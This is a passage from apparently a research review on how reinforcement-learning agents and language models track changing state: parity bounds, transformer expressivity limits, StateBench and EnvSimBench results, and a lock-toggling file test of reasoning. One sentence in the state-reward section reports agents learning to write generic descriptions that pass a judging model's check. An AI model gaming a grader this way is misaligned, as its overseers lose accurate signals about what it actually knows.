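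The steps that the agent controls need a further assumption. Allchin supposes that the agent's later choices depend neither on its move at step t nor on any symbol that follows. Each controlled step is then also an average over permutations, possibly with unequal weights, and cannot increase the differences either. If m of the later steps are random and the automaton has |Q| states,

d ≤ 2 √|Q| · σᵐ.

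The factor 2√|Q| comes from converting the largest difference between states into a Euclidean distance and back.

Now let the agent control each of the s later steps with probability c. A controlled step multiplies the limit by at most 1 and a random step by σ, so on average each step multiplies it by c + (1 − c)σ. Together with the first inequality, this gives

signal from step t ≤ B √|Q| · (c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ.

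For parity with control on half the steps, σ = 0 and c = 0.5, so the last factor is 0.5ˢ. This is the probability that the agent controls every remaining step, since one random symbol erases the move's influence. Episodes run up to 32 steps, and the factor is 0.5 with one step left, 0.03 with five, and 0.00098 with ten. An untrained agent is even worse off because it picks 0 and 1 about equally often, so its own later moves randomize the parity as thoroughly as the environment's do.

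Reward may still be able to teach parity despite the bound, and PPO did make some progress. The bound's assumption fails when an agent reacts to later symbols. For instance, the agent can remember a random symbol and cancel its effect by repeating it on a later turn, since two 0s or two 1s leave the parity unchanged. Moves near the end of an episode also keep a strong signal, and a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns from late moves can change how it processes early ones.

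The bound also doesn't explain why larger counters are harder. With half control, the factor per step is 0.75 for k = 3 and 0.98 for k = 11, so the bound permits a larger signal for k = 11, which agents learn worse. An exact calculation shows that the state's influence on the outcome roughly halves with each random symbol in these counters, so it doesn't explain the difference between k = 3 and k = 11 either. Better support comes from a task in which the agent must complete a sequence of requests and cannot lose afterward. Random symbols never erase that success, and agents learn the task.

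The contrast with direct training fits the general theory of learning parity. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) explains that neural networks are believed to need exponentially many examples to learn the parity of random bits from the final answer alone, but they can learn it efficiently when the examples include the intermediate steps. Allchin's capacity test supplies those steps, while the reward at the end of an episode does not.

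Language-model agents can also get a weak training signal. Wang, Gui and colleagues' *RAGEN-2* (2026) studies training that compares several attempts at the same prompt. The signal from the task is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the attempts' rewards, so it vanishes when all attempts earn the same reward. The parts of the training objective that keep the model close to its starting point and its output varied still apply. The model may then write reasoning that varies between attempts but hardly depends on the prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this template collapse, and reduced it by training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards. Such reasoning cannot track a changing state, even if it looks plausible.

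### What helped on a hard counter

Allchin tried several changes on mod_5, a counter that PPO often failed to learn.

| Change | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| An action that leaves the state as it is | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| An extra symbol that sometimes reveals the state | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| The same symbol, and a loss for predicting it | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The holding action lets the agent steer to a winning remainder and stay there on the steps it controls. It improved play much more than it improved the encoding of the state. The extra symbol names the current state one time in ten and is otherwise drawn at random from the same vocabulary. The prediction loss also trains the network to guess the symbol before seeing it, which requires no outside labels. Together, the symbol and the prediction loss matched the reference agent's probe gap of about 0.47. When the symbol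 was always random, the prediction loss did not help.

Most of the improvement came from the observations, which make the task easier because the agent no longer has to work out the state from the history alone. The prediction loss mattered more on episodes of 65 to 128 steps, far longer than those in training. It raised the reward on these longer episodes from 0.61 to 0.80.

### Checksums and business processes

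To see whether hard structures occur outside invented tasks, Allchin used a program that infers an automaton from labeled examples. The barcode checksum, on which the trained agent did no better than random play, is a permutation automaton. A rule that tests divisibility by 7 is also one, and PPO learned it only partly, with a reward of 0.65. Training the agent to predict either the true state or a fully informative extra symbol raised its reward on that rule to the optimum.

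Allchin also inferred automata from seven public logs of real processes, including procurement, hospital care, loan applications and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven. Five had only two states, and a case that reached the second state stayed there. In the other two, the result depended only on the last few events. Both findings are narrow, because Allchin chose the checksums for their hard structure, and a two-state automaton leaves out nearly everything that a person handling a loan application has to track.

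### A trial with language models

Allchin repeated parts of the experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. The model read each step as tool output, and the symbols had unfamiliar names so that it couldn't recognize the counter. It answered with a single action and no written reasoning, so it couldn't store the count in its own text.

The first test measured how well the models could learn the state from direct instruction, without reward. Allchin fine-tuned models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to name the current state. On the counters with k of 3 or more, the models recovered 0.48 to 0.62 of the possible improvement over chance in episodes of 8 steps, but only 0.13 to 0.25 in episodes of 24 steps. At 24 steps, the largest model was no more than 0.04 better than the smallest. These figures come from one run per combination, and what the models learned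 from this fine-tuning may be less than the most they could hold. The results also provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which normally write out reasoning before they act.

Allchin then trained the 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on divisibility by 7, in episodes of 8 steps with control on 80% of them. An agent that remembers only the last symbol can earn up to 0.71 of the optimal reward, and one that remembers the last four can earn up to 0.96. All six runs spent time between 0.47 and 0.68 of the optimal reward. Five then climbed to between 0.95 and 1.05 (values above 1 are sampling noise), but none stayed there. Four of these fell to 0.13, below the 0.18 that random play earns, and the fifth returned to its earlier level.

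An agent's reward did not rise and fall with how well it encoded the state. Before any training on reward, a probe at the point of decision already identified the remainder with an accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.14 to 0.20. A successful probe after training is therefore no evidence that reward taught the model the state. The collapsed agents had a planning gap. In one collapsed run, the probe still reached 0.78 while the agent earned 0.06 of the optimal reward. In another run, two saved versions 15 updates apart both earned high rewards, but the probe's accuracy was 1.00 on one and 0.46 on the other.

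The same caution applies to small networks. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested whether a bonus for exploring makes an agent's memory encode more of the hidden state, and found that it did not. In one task, a probe on an untrained memory network with random weights could identify the cue that the agent had to remember, with an accuracy of 0.94 to 1.00. Probe results on a trained agent should therefore be compared with results on the untrained network.

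### Rewarding the agent for knowing the state

If the final reward provides too little information about the state, training can reward the agent for knowing the state. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this in the case of parity. It proves that, under its assumptions, rewarding each step of a written calculation lets a transformer learn all the steps at once.

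Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, applied the idea to a small model that sees images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on five kinds of task, including box-pushing puzzles and control of a robot arm. At each turn the model had to describe the current state, choose an action and predict the next state. A language model compared both descriptions with the truth, and the agent earned

r = 0.5 · match(described state, true state) + 0.5 · match(predicted state, true next state)

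on top of the reward for the task. The training also estimated the advantage separately for each turn, so that a good description earned credit at the turn where it occurred.

After training, agents that gave only an action scored 0.28 on average, and agents that reasoned freely scored 0.67. Requiring agents to describe the current state and predict the next one, without checking either for accuracy, raised the average to 0.76. Adding a reward for accuracy and separate credit for each turn raised it to 0.82. Most of the improvement came from having the model write before acting, and rewarding accuracy added at most 0.06. In the box-pushing puzzle, these two additions raised the score more, from 0.61 to 0.79. Agents that described the current state without predicting the next one averaged 0.56, worse than free reasoning, because they never completed a robot-arm task.

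Some agents rewarded for accurate descriptions learned to write generic ones that passed the judging model's check but included little about the current situation. *Role-Agent* (2026) limits one form of this problem by using prediction accuracy only to scale the task reward, so a failed attempt gets no reward for plausible predictions.

Later methods don't always need access to the true state. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the model predicts what the environment will return after an action and earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to the actual response, and 0 otherwise. It then trains on task reward as usual. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, this raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 81.0% with task reward alone to 87.9%. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, an 8-billion-parameter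 model went from 38.0% to 43.7%. Training a model to reproduce the environment's exact words instead, with no training on task reward, lowered its success rate on the household tasks from 13.0% before any training to 2.8%. These results resemble Allchin's results with a prediction loss on mod_5, but the study measured task success, not whether the models encoded the hidden state.

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) split the agent into two models, much as Kaelbling and colleagues had divided it into a state estimator and a policy. One model keeps a list of statements about the environment, each with a label from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other chooses actions from that list and the latest observation, without the full history. The first model is rewarded for consistent updates, true statements, use of the whole range of labels, and success at the task. Compared with training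 on task reward alone, this method raised average success across three kinds of text game from 58.3% to 72.8% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 74.0% to 79.3% with a 4-billion-parameter one, but it lowered the larger model's success in the cooking game from 75.5% to 69.0%. The state-keeping model did not learn from reward alone, because Singh and colleagues had first trained it on examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini.

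### Invalid actions and loops

Agents trained on reward often repeat an action that has just failed, or go back and forth between two places. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, attribute this to a mismatch between the agent's picture of the environment and how the environment works. As a remedy, they reduce the agent's reward by one fortieth of the reward for success whenever an observation repeats an earlier one from the same episode.

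They trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on ALFWorld, one with the penalty and one without. After 100 training steps, 37.0% of the penalized agent's observations were repeats, compared with 59.3% for the other agent. The penalized agent made 4.65 failed actions per episode after the first one, compared with 9.87, and found the object it was looking for in 87.5% of episodes, compared with 76.6%. In a longer run, 11.53% of the penalized agent's steps were repetitive, compared with 45.31% for an agent trained with GiGPO, another reward-based method. On a simulated shopping site, the gap was much smaller, at 40.83% against 43.25%.

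These figures show better behavior but do not establish that the agent knows more about the state. In the comparison with GiGPO, both agents chose valid actions nearly all the time, and the penalized agent's advantage was that it avoided repeating failures. It may have learned only to try a different action when it sees the same observation again. Dupty and colleagues inferred the mismatch from the agent's actions, without probing the network.

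Training on task reward alone can reduce loops. A research agent in *LiteResearcher* (2026) repeated searches and page visits less often as it trained, without a special penalty for repetition. The average number of turns fell from about 30 to 24, and the share of attempts that ran out of context fell from 28% to 2%.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as repeating a tool call and getting the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of programming-based tasks even with its full history, and in 57.3% when it had only summaries of earlier steps. *DeLoop*'s training method uses no reward. It takes each repeated call from the model's own attempts, finds the first later action that is different and non-repetitive, and trains the model to prefer that action to the repeated one. When Qwen3-8B worked from summaries, this training cut loops from 57.3% to 6.1% of tasks, but success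 barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops were therefore a small part of what held Qwen3-8B back, although stronger models also fail more often on tasks in which they loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the tasks in which it looped and 12% of the others.

Penalizing repetition also makes sense only if a repeated observation is useless, which is a reasonable assumption when only the agent changes the environment. But an agent waiting for another program to unlock a file has to check the lock more than once, and each check gives it new information even if the file is still locked.

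## Can a language model work out the current state from a list of changes?

A conventional program can apply a list of changes in order, but a transformer that has to answer immediately processes the whole list in parallel. It can take only a fixed number of internal steps, however long the list is. Theorists have worked out which kinds of change this makes difficult. Their results apply to models that write nothing before answering, so they don't transfer directly to an agent that reasons in text.

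### One pass through a transformer

A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position collect information from all earlier positions at once, and then a small network processes each position separately. The text can be thousands of tokens long, while the stack can have as few as six layers.

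The most obvious way to track state is to use one layer per change, so 100 changes would need 100 layers. Liu and colleagues call any solution that needs far fewer layers than changes a shortcut. For parity, a single layer is enough, because the order of the toggles doesn't matter and the network only has to count them. In the log-file example, the four events after the start were toggle, nothing, toggle, toggle. Attention can average over them to get 0.75, or three toggles in four events. The small network then converts "three" into "odd", which means unlocked.

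The small network has to learn which counts are even and which are odd, so it can fail on counts it rarely saw in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on random sequences in which half the symbols were toggles. Accuracy fell when they changed that share, and fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate on the longer sequences. The same weakness may explain why the plain transformer in Allchin's capacity test did no better than chance on long parity sequences.

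### When the order of changes matters

The result of a series of swaps depends on their order, so counting them is not enough. Suppose three files are arranged A, B, C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, but doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

With three items, a fixed number of layers is still enough. Every rearrangement of three items is a rotation, sometimes combined with one particular swap, and a swap reverses the direction of the rotations that follow. So the network can keep two counters, one tracking whether the number of swaps is odd and the other tracking the net rotation modulo 3. Five is the smallest number of items for which no such set of counters exists.

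There is a more general shortcut, which combines the changes with each other before applying them to a state. If a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are four rearrangements in order, then

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃).

One layer can combine neighboring pairs, the next can combine the pairs into fours, and so on. The group doubles at each round, so seven rounds cover 100 changes, because 2⁷ = 128. Liu and colleagues prove three results about a finite automaton that runs for T steps:

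- A transformer can always simulate it with a number of layers proportional to log T.
- If the automaton can be decomposed into counters and overwritable memory cells, the number of layers need not grow with T at all. Such automata are called solvable.
- If it cannot, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate it at every length, unless TC⁰ = NC¹. This result assumes that the network's width grows at most polynomially with T and the precision of its numbers at most as log T bits.

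TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs. Theorists expect the two classes to differ, but this is unproven, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still states it as an assumption. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers in TC⁰ when they answer directly.

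### Networks that carry a state forward

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that the common versions of these models are also confined to TC⁰, even though they seem better suited to the task. They carry an internal state from token to token, as recurrent networks do, but with an update rule simple enough to run in parallel. Under the same assumption, they cannot work out the result of arbitrarily long sequences of rearrangements of five items, although an ordinary recurrent network can. The same limit applies to following chess moves written as start and end squares, and to evaluating Python code in general.

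*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) shows that state-space models easily track a memory cell whose value is repeatedly overwritten, a task on which transformers fail. But a single layer of a diagonal state-space model, which updates each component of its state separately, cannot track any group of changes in which order matters, according to *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026).

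Some newer architectures avoid the limit. *M²RNN* (2026) returns to a non-linear recurrence for this reason. Gated DeltaNet keeps a linear one, in which the state is a matrix S:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ.

Here k is a vector of length 1 that selects where to write, v is what to write, β is how strongly to write, and α is how much of the old matrix to keep. With α = β = 1, the update erases whatever was stored under k and puts v in its place, like assigning a new value to a variable. If β can go up to 2, the network can also swap two rows of S. For example, when α = 1, β = 2, v = 0 and k = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, where e₁ and e₂ select the first two rows, the factor I − 2kkᵀ exchanges those rows and leaves the others alone.

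*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests these predictions with StateBench, a benchmark that sorts changes into four levels of difficulty. The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters from scratch on lists of 8 to 256 changes, then tested them on lists of up to 64,000.

| Kind of change | Example | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
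| Write once | let x = 4 | fails on much longer lists | perfect at all lengths |
| Overwrite | x = 2 | fails on much longer lists | perfect at all lengths |
| Update from own value | x = x + 5 | fails on longer lists | perfect at all lengths |
| Swap | exchange x and y | not fully learned | learned, but fails on longer lists |

In the log-file example, a command that locks the file overwrites its state, while a toggle updates the state based on its current value. On swaps, the Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 stayed accurate on lists up to about ten times the training length. The version with β limited to 1 got worse as soon as the lists exceeded the training length.

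The restricted version's success on the third level was surprising because an earlier proof had shown that such networks cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of symbols is even or odd. That proof assumed exact arithmetic. The StateBench paper constructs a case in which rounding makes the internal state alternate between two values, and so track parity. Theoretical limits can therefore depend on how a network rounds its numbers.

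Although the transformers failed on swaps, Liu and colleagues had trained transformers to over 99% accuracy on sequences of 100 rearrangements of five items, counting the best of 20 runs. They gave their networks the correct state after every change during training, whereas StateBench supplies only the final state. When they hid many of the intermediate states, transformers sometimes failed to learn the task, while the LSTM still learned it. The training signal may therefore account for much of the difference, as it did in Allchin's experiments.

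### What trained transformers do inside

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for the method that trained transformers use to work out the current state. They generated a million sequences, each with 100 rearrangements of three or five items, and trained small language models, mostly Pythia-160M, to predict the order of the items after every rearrangement. Each model learned one of two methods.

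The first is the pairing method described above. The position of the eighth rearrangement in a list, a₇, holds the combination a₆a₇ after the first layer, a₄a₅a₆a₇ after the second, and all eight after the third, which gives the current order. The middle layers hold a summary of recent changes instead of the current state, so a probe for the state in those layers would not detect it at late positions, even in a network that goes on to give the right answer.

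In the second method, early layers work out whether the overall rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps, and the number needed for a given rearrangement is either always even or always odd, so this rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five items. Later layers find the right order among the remaining 60 by a version of the pairing method.

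Two kinds of evidence support this account. Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first rearrangement in a list, which changed the model's answer. They then copied activations from the original run into the altered one, layer by layer, and checked when the original answer returned. The stretch of positions they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the size of the groups. The share of positions at which a probe could read the final order also grew roughly exponentially with depth. In models that used the second method, a probe could read the odd-or-even fact several layers before it could read the order.

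Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign that any model updated the state one change at a time. They consider their evidence consistent with the two methods, but not proof that the models use exactly these, since other methods might produce similar evidence.

Models using either method were accurate on sequences up to about the length they were trained on and then got worse abruptly, but those using the pure pairing method generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned. Training a model on the odd-or-even question first made it learn the second method. These were small models trained on an abstract puzzle, and it is not yet known whether large models use the same methods to follow a story or a folder of files.

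### Direct tests of language models

The early tests used short lists. Besides the line of people who swap places, Rezaee and colleagues tested people swapping objects and switches that control lights. After two or more swaps in the line task, Llama 3 70B scored between 34% and 66% when it answered directly and between 72% and 90% when it wrote out its reasoning. Chance is about 50%. GPT-3.5 gained much less. With reasoning, its score after one swap rose from 54% to 85%, but its score after two swaps was only 56%. These models are now old, and three people have only six possible orders, so the test is weak evidence about the theoretical limits.

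StateBench tests newer models on much longer lists. Among open models, it compares Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with a hybrid of the same size that includes Gated DeltaNet layers with β up to 2. In a multiple-choice test, both scored about 90% on overwrites but no better than chance on swaps, whatever the list length. The hybrid's architecture can represent swaps, but the model evidently didn't learn to track them from ordinary pretraining.

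Wording also mattered. The models did much better when the same changes were presented as "magic numbers" hidden in ordinary text, a format familiar from a well-known benchmark, than as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) similarly tested how robust state tracking was in ChatGPT, now a historical system, including with partly synthetic language.

A harder version of StateBench required four commercial models from September 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to write the final state themselves. All four did well on values that were written once or overwritten. Their performance fell to chance on swaps and on updates that compute a variable's new value from its old one, once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The median StateBench problem has 49 changes in roughly 1,300 tokens, so 10,000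 tokens correspond to about 400 changes.

The StateBench paper calls these reasoning models but doesn't specify how much they could write before answering or whether they could run code. The result shows that good models of autumn 2026 can lose track of several hundred dependent changes, but it doesn't show whether they still would if they could write at length and run code. Stronger models have appeared since.

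It is unclear how often real tasks contain such changes. One indirect sign is sensitivity, the share of steps at which altering a variable's value could alter the final result. In StateBench, median sensitivity is 8% for write-once values and overwrites, and about 75% for the two harder kinds of change. Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, tend to have either very low or very high sensitivity, which suggests that both easier and harder changes are common in code. By contrast, none of the business processes in Allchin's study was a permutation automaton.

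### Predicting what one command changes

To follow a list of changes, a model also has to know what each change does. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately on seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of the 400 problems supplied the complete, correct current state of a simulated system, a command, and the code that carries out the command. The model had to predict the system's reply and every change to the stored data, but it didn't have to track any history because it was given the starting state.

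When the command changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state correctly in 99% to 100% of cases. When it changed something, they did so in only 10% to 23%. Letting them reason first barely helped, with scores of 19% to 25%. A larger set, with 100 problems for each number of changes, gives more detail:

| Changes made by the command | Correct final states, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
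| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

A program that always predicted "no change" would score 100% on the first row, so the results there are less impressive than they look. Scores fall in the rows below partly because one wrong field makes the whole answer wrong, but this strict scoring doesn't explain the whole decline. Gemini got 81% of single changes right. If it had the same chance on each of five independent changes, it would get all five right 35% of the time, but its actual score was 5%.

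Some of the remaining difference comes from values that were never in the input, so the models could not have known them, rather than from failures of state tracking. For example, one command checks a login code and updates five fields, including a time stamp taken from the system's clock when the command runs. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but was off by 34 seconds on the time, so its answer counted as wrong. Between 23% and 28% of the failures with three or more changes involved a value of this kind.

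The number of changes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar makes ten changes, but they all follow one pattern, and six models got this right. This accounts for much of the rise at seven changes.

The models also made errors that the clock and the scoring don't explain. In one problem, the data showed a task as "in progress", and the command was to mark it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the system would refuse because the task was already completed. Models also tended to miss side effects, such as a new entry in a log. An agent would have trouble noticing many such errors from the reply. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong predictions with three or more changes had exactly the right reply text. An agent that relies on a reply such as "Equipment returned successfully" may therefore not know everything its command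 did.

### What the limit means for an agent that can write

The theoretical limit disappears when a model can write down intermediate results. Each result becomes part of the input for the next step, so the fixed stack of layers only has to apply one change to the last written state. In the log file example, the model would write "unlocked, locked, unlocked". *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested this on rearrangements of five items. Transformers that answered without written steps were mostly about 20% accurate, the same as guessing, while those trained to write the partial results could solve the task.

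What a transformer can compute depends on how many intermediate steps it writes out. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the length, the model gains little. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023). An agent that has to follow 400 swaps will therefore probably need to write out something like 400 intermediate states, and a short summary of its reasoning may not be enough.

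These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a model copies 400 states without error. Liu and colleagues did get transformers to track parity perfectly on longer sequences, but this took training designed to make the models write each state and attend mainly to recent text.

The limit is also a poor explanation for the failures of current models. It concerns lists of unlimited length, but a network that combines changes in pairs needs only nine rounds for 400 changes, because 2⁹ = 512. A model with a few dozen layers should have room for that, even if each round takes more than one layer. The limit for non-solvable automata doesn't apply to updates such as x = x + 5, on which the commercial models also failed, or to the counters on which Allchin's Qwen2.5 models got worse between 8 and 24 steps. In these cases, the more likely cause is that training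 didn't produce a method that stays reliable over long lists.

An agent that can run code can write a short program to replay the changes instead of tracking them itself, and the length of the list then hardly matters. The program still needs the right rule for each change, and *EnvSimBench* suggests that models often get those rules wrong when a command has side effects. If the agent can query the live system, it can avoid the problems of long lists and wrong rules by rereading the affected records.

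## Does reasoning before each action keep an agent up to date?

Writing out intermediate results lets a transformer follow changes that it cannot reliably follow in a single pass. An agent that reasons before each action could therefore work out the current state from the history, and it could also use earlier reasoning left in the context as notes. Mouseli and Moayedi separated these two effects in the lock-toggling test that the log-file example is based on.

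### The lock-toggling test

The agent manages a small file system with three log files and a report. Each file is in either the /logs or the /archive folder, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked one, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn, for up to eight turns.

The first message shows whether each file is locked. Three times during the episode, a background job picks a file at random and flips its lock. The agent learns which file changed but not whether it is now locked. It can use a turn to run a command that shows whether one file is locked. All messages and commands stay in the prompt, so the prompt always contains enough information to work out which files are locked.

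The system refuses to move or delete a locked file, so the measure counts attempts. The violation rate is

V = attempts to move or delete a locked file in /logs / all attempts to move or delete a file in /logs.

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B can both run with reasoning switched on or off, using the same weights. With reasoning on, the model writes a block of thought and then a short reply ending in a command. Mouseli and Moayedi varied how much of this text later prompts contained: only the command, the whole reply, or the thoughts as well. They defined the effects of generating and of retaining reasoning as

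Δ_gen = V(no reasoning, commands kept) − V(reasoning, commands kept)

Δ_ret = V(reasoning, commands kept) − V(reasoning, everything kept).

The table gives violation rates, with the share of fully successful episodes in brackets. The last column comes from longer episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles.

| Agent | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, commands kept | 22.8% (44%) | 15.2% (35%) | 28.5% (40%) |
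| Reasoning, commands kept | 1.9% (76%) | 4.8% (53%) | 4.6% (67%) |
| Reasoning, replies kept | 2.3% (74%) | 3.7% (53%) | 4.8% (67%) |
| Reasoning, everything kept | 1.4% (76%) | 3.4% (65%) | 1.7% (75%) |

For Qwen3-8B in the eight-turn episodes, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, while retaining it made a difference of 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Generating reasoning also had the larger effect for Qwen3.5-9B, but this is less certain because the effect of retaining it could be as large as 44% of the effect of generating it. Retaining reasoning also raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate, mainly because the model locked the report more often.

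Reasoning lowered the violation rate at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, by 20.5 points at 8 billion and 11.5 points at 14 billion. A lack of checking does not explain the failures without reasoning, since Qwen3-8B displayed a file's lock about three times per episode without reasoning and about 1.6 times with it. The reasoning agents also archived more files, so they did not avoid violations by doing less.

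### When earlier reasoning helps

In the sixteen-turn episodes, the agent reasoned at every turn, but keeping all its earlier reasoning still cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. Keeping only the short replies did not help. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test which property of the longer episodes caused this.

Earlier reasoning also helps an agent that doesn't reason at the moment of acting. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and had the model answer each one directly, with or without its earlier reasoning. Including that reasoning cut violations per 100 decisions from 5.25 to 1.25 for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the improvement came from acting less. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files when it relied on earlier reasoning, and 67 when it reasoned afresh without it.

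Seeing its earlier reasoning in its history may also make an agent more likely to keep reasoning. In a plain-text format without a dedicated thought block, Qwen3-8B wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning on 87% of turns when its history showed only commands, and on 13% when its history included earlier reasoning. Its violation rate was 17.7% with only commands in the history and 7.6% with earlier reasoning included.

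### Notes that a later toggle makes wrong

A note describes the state at the time the agent wrote it. Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when the state then changes. For each model, they collected 150 situations in which the agent's last note about a file was correct. They ran each situation twice, once unchanged and once with a new toggle of that file added.

In half the situations, the note read "unlocked" and the toggle then locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when it could not, so the stale notes increased its errors. Qwen3.5-9B moved the file in 17 cases with its notes and 20 without them, so the notes did not increase its errors.

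The study uses update sensitivity to measure the agent's response to a toggle. This is the average change in how often the agent moves the file, counted as positive when the change fits the new lock state. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no net response. With notes visible, fresh reasoning raised update sensitivity from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B. Even a perfectly informed agent could score below 1, because it may have another useful command to run first.

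Still, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases even when it reasoned first. In all 21, the background job had already toggled the same file earlier, and the model concluded that the file was unlocked. In 11 of them, it wrote that the job had toggled the file "again". The model seems to have miscounted two identical events. Mouseli and Moayedi then labeled each notice with the command it followed and told the model that each notice was a separate event. In a new comparison, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 of 75. The labels had no clear effect when the model did not reason.

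### Filler, borrowed reasoning and a correct table

The improvement might not depend on what the model writes, because reasoning also adds text and therefore computation. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and put different text before the command. These prompts differ from the full episodes, so their rates can be compared only with each other.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
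|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 / 43 (49%) | 21 / 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 27 / 58 (47%) | 21 / 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 / 28 (82%) | 10 / 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 / 101 (32%) | 20 / 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 (6%) | 2 / 46 (4%) |

The dots had no effect, and fluent reasoning about the wrong history did not lower the rate per attempt, so the benefit depends on what the reasoning contains.

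In the most informative control, the agents had a table of locks. Both models answered questions about the locks almost perfectly with the table, yet they often tried to move files that it listed as locked. The table lowered the rate of violations per attempt, but it also led the agents to make more than twice as many attempts, so the number of violations did not fall. Qwen3-8B displayed a lock 18 times with the table and 155 times without it.

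### Swapping the reasoning

If the action depends on the written reasoning, wrong reasoning should produce the wrong action. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in the starting lock state of one log file, had the model reason about each, and swapped the reasoning between them.

Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it used its own reasoning. When given reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. With the same reasoning and a history in which the file was unlocked, it moved the file in 45, so the history made little difference once the model had that reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B, given reasoning written for the unlocked version, moved the file in 41 of 104 pairs with either history.

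A harder version toggled the file's lock once before the decision, so the opening value was stale. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B followed the stale value. In 122 pairs, it moved the file 17 times when the file was now locked and 4 times when it was now unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the file 4 times when locked and 37 times when unlocked. With swapped reasoning, the counts were 39 and 4.

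The second model, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved differently. In 303 pairs, reasoning cut its mistaken moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 but did not increase its useful moves of the unlocked file, which numbered 13 without reasoning and 12 with it. Swapping the reasoning changed little.

### Asking the model about the state

Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether a file was locked. They scored each answer by how much more probable the model made "locked" than "unlocked", and evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen locked file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unlocked one. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a consistently reversed ranking gives 0.

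| | Last written value still correct | Last written value stale |
|---|---|---|
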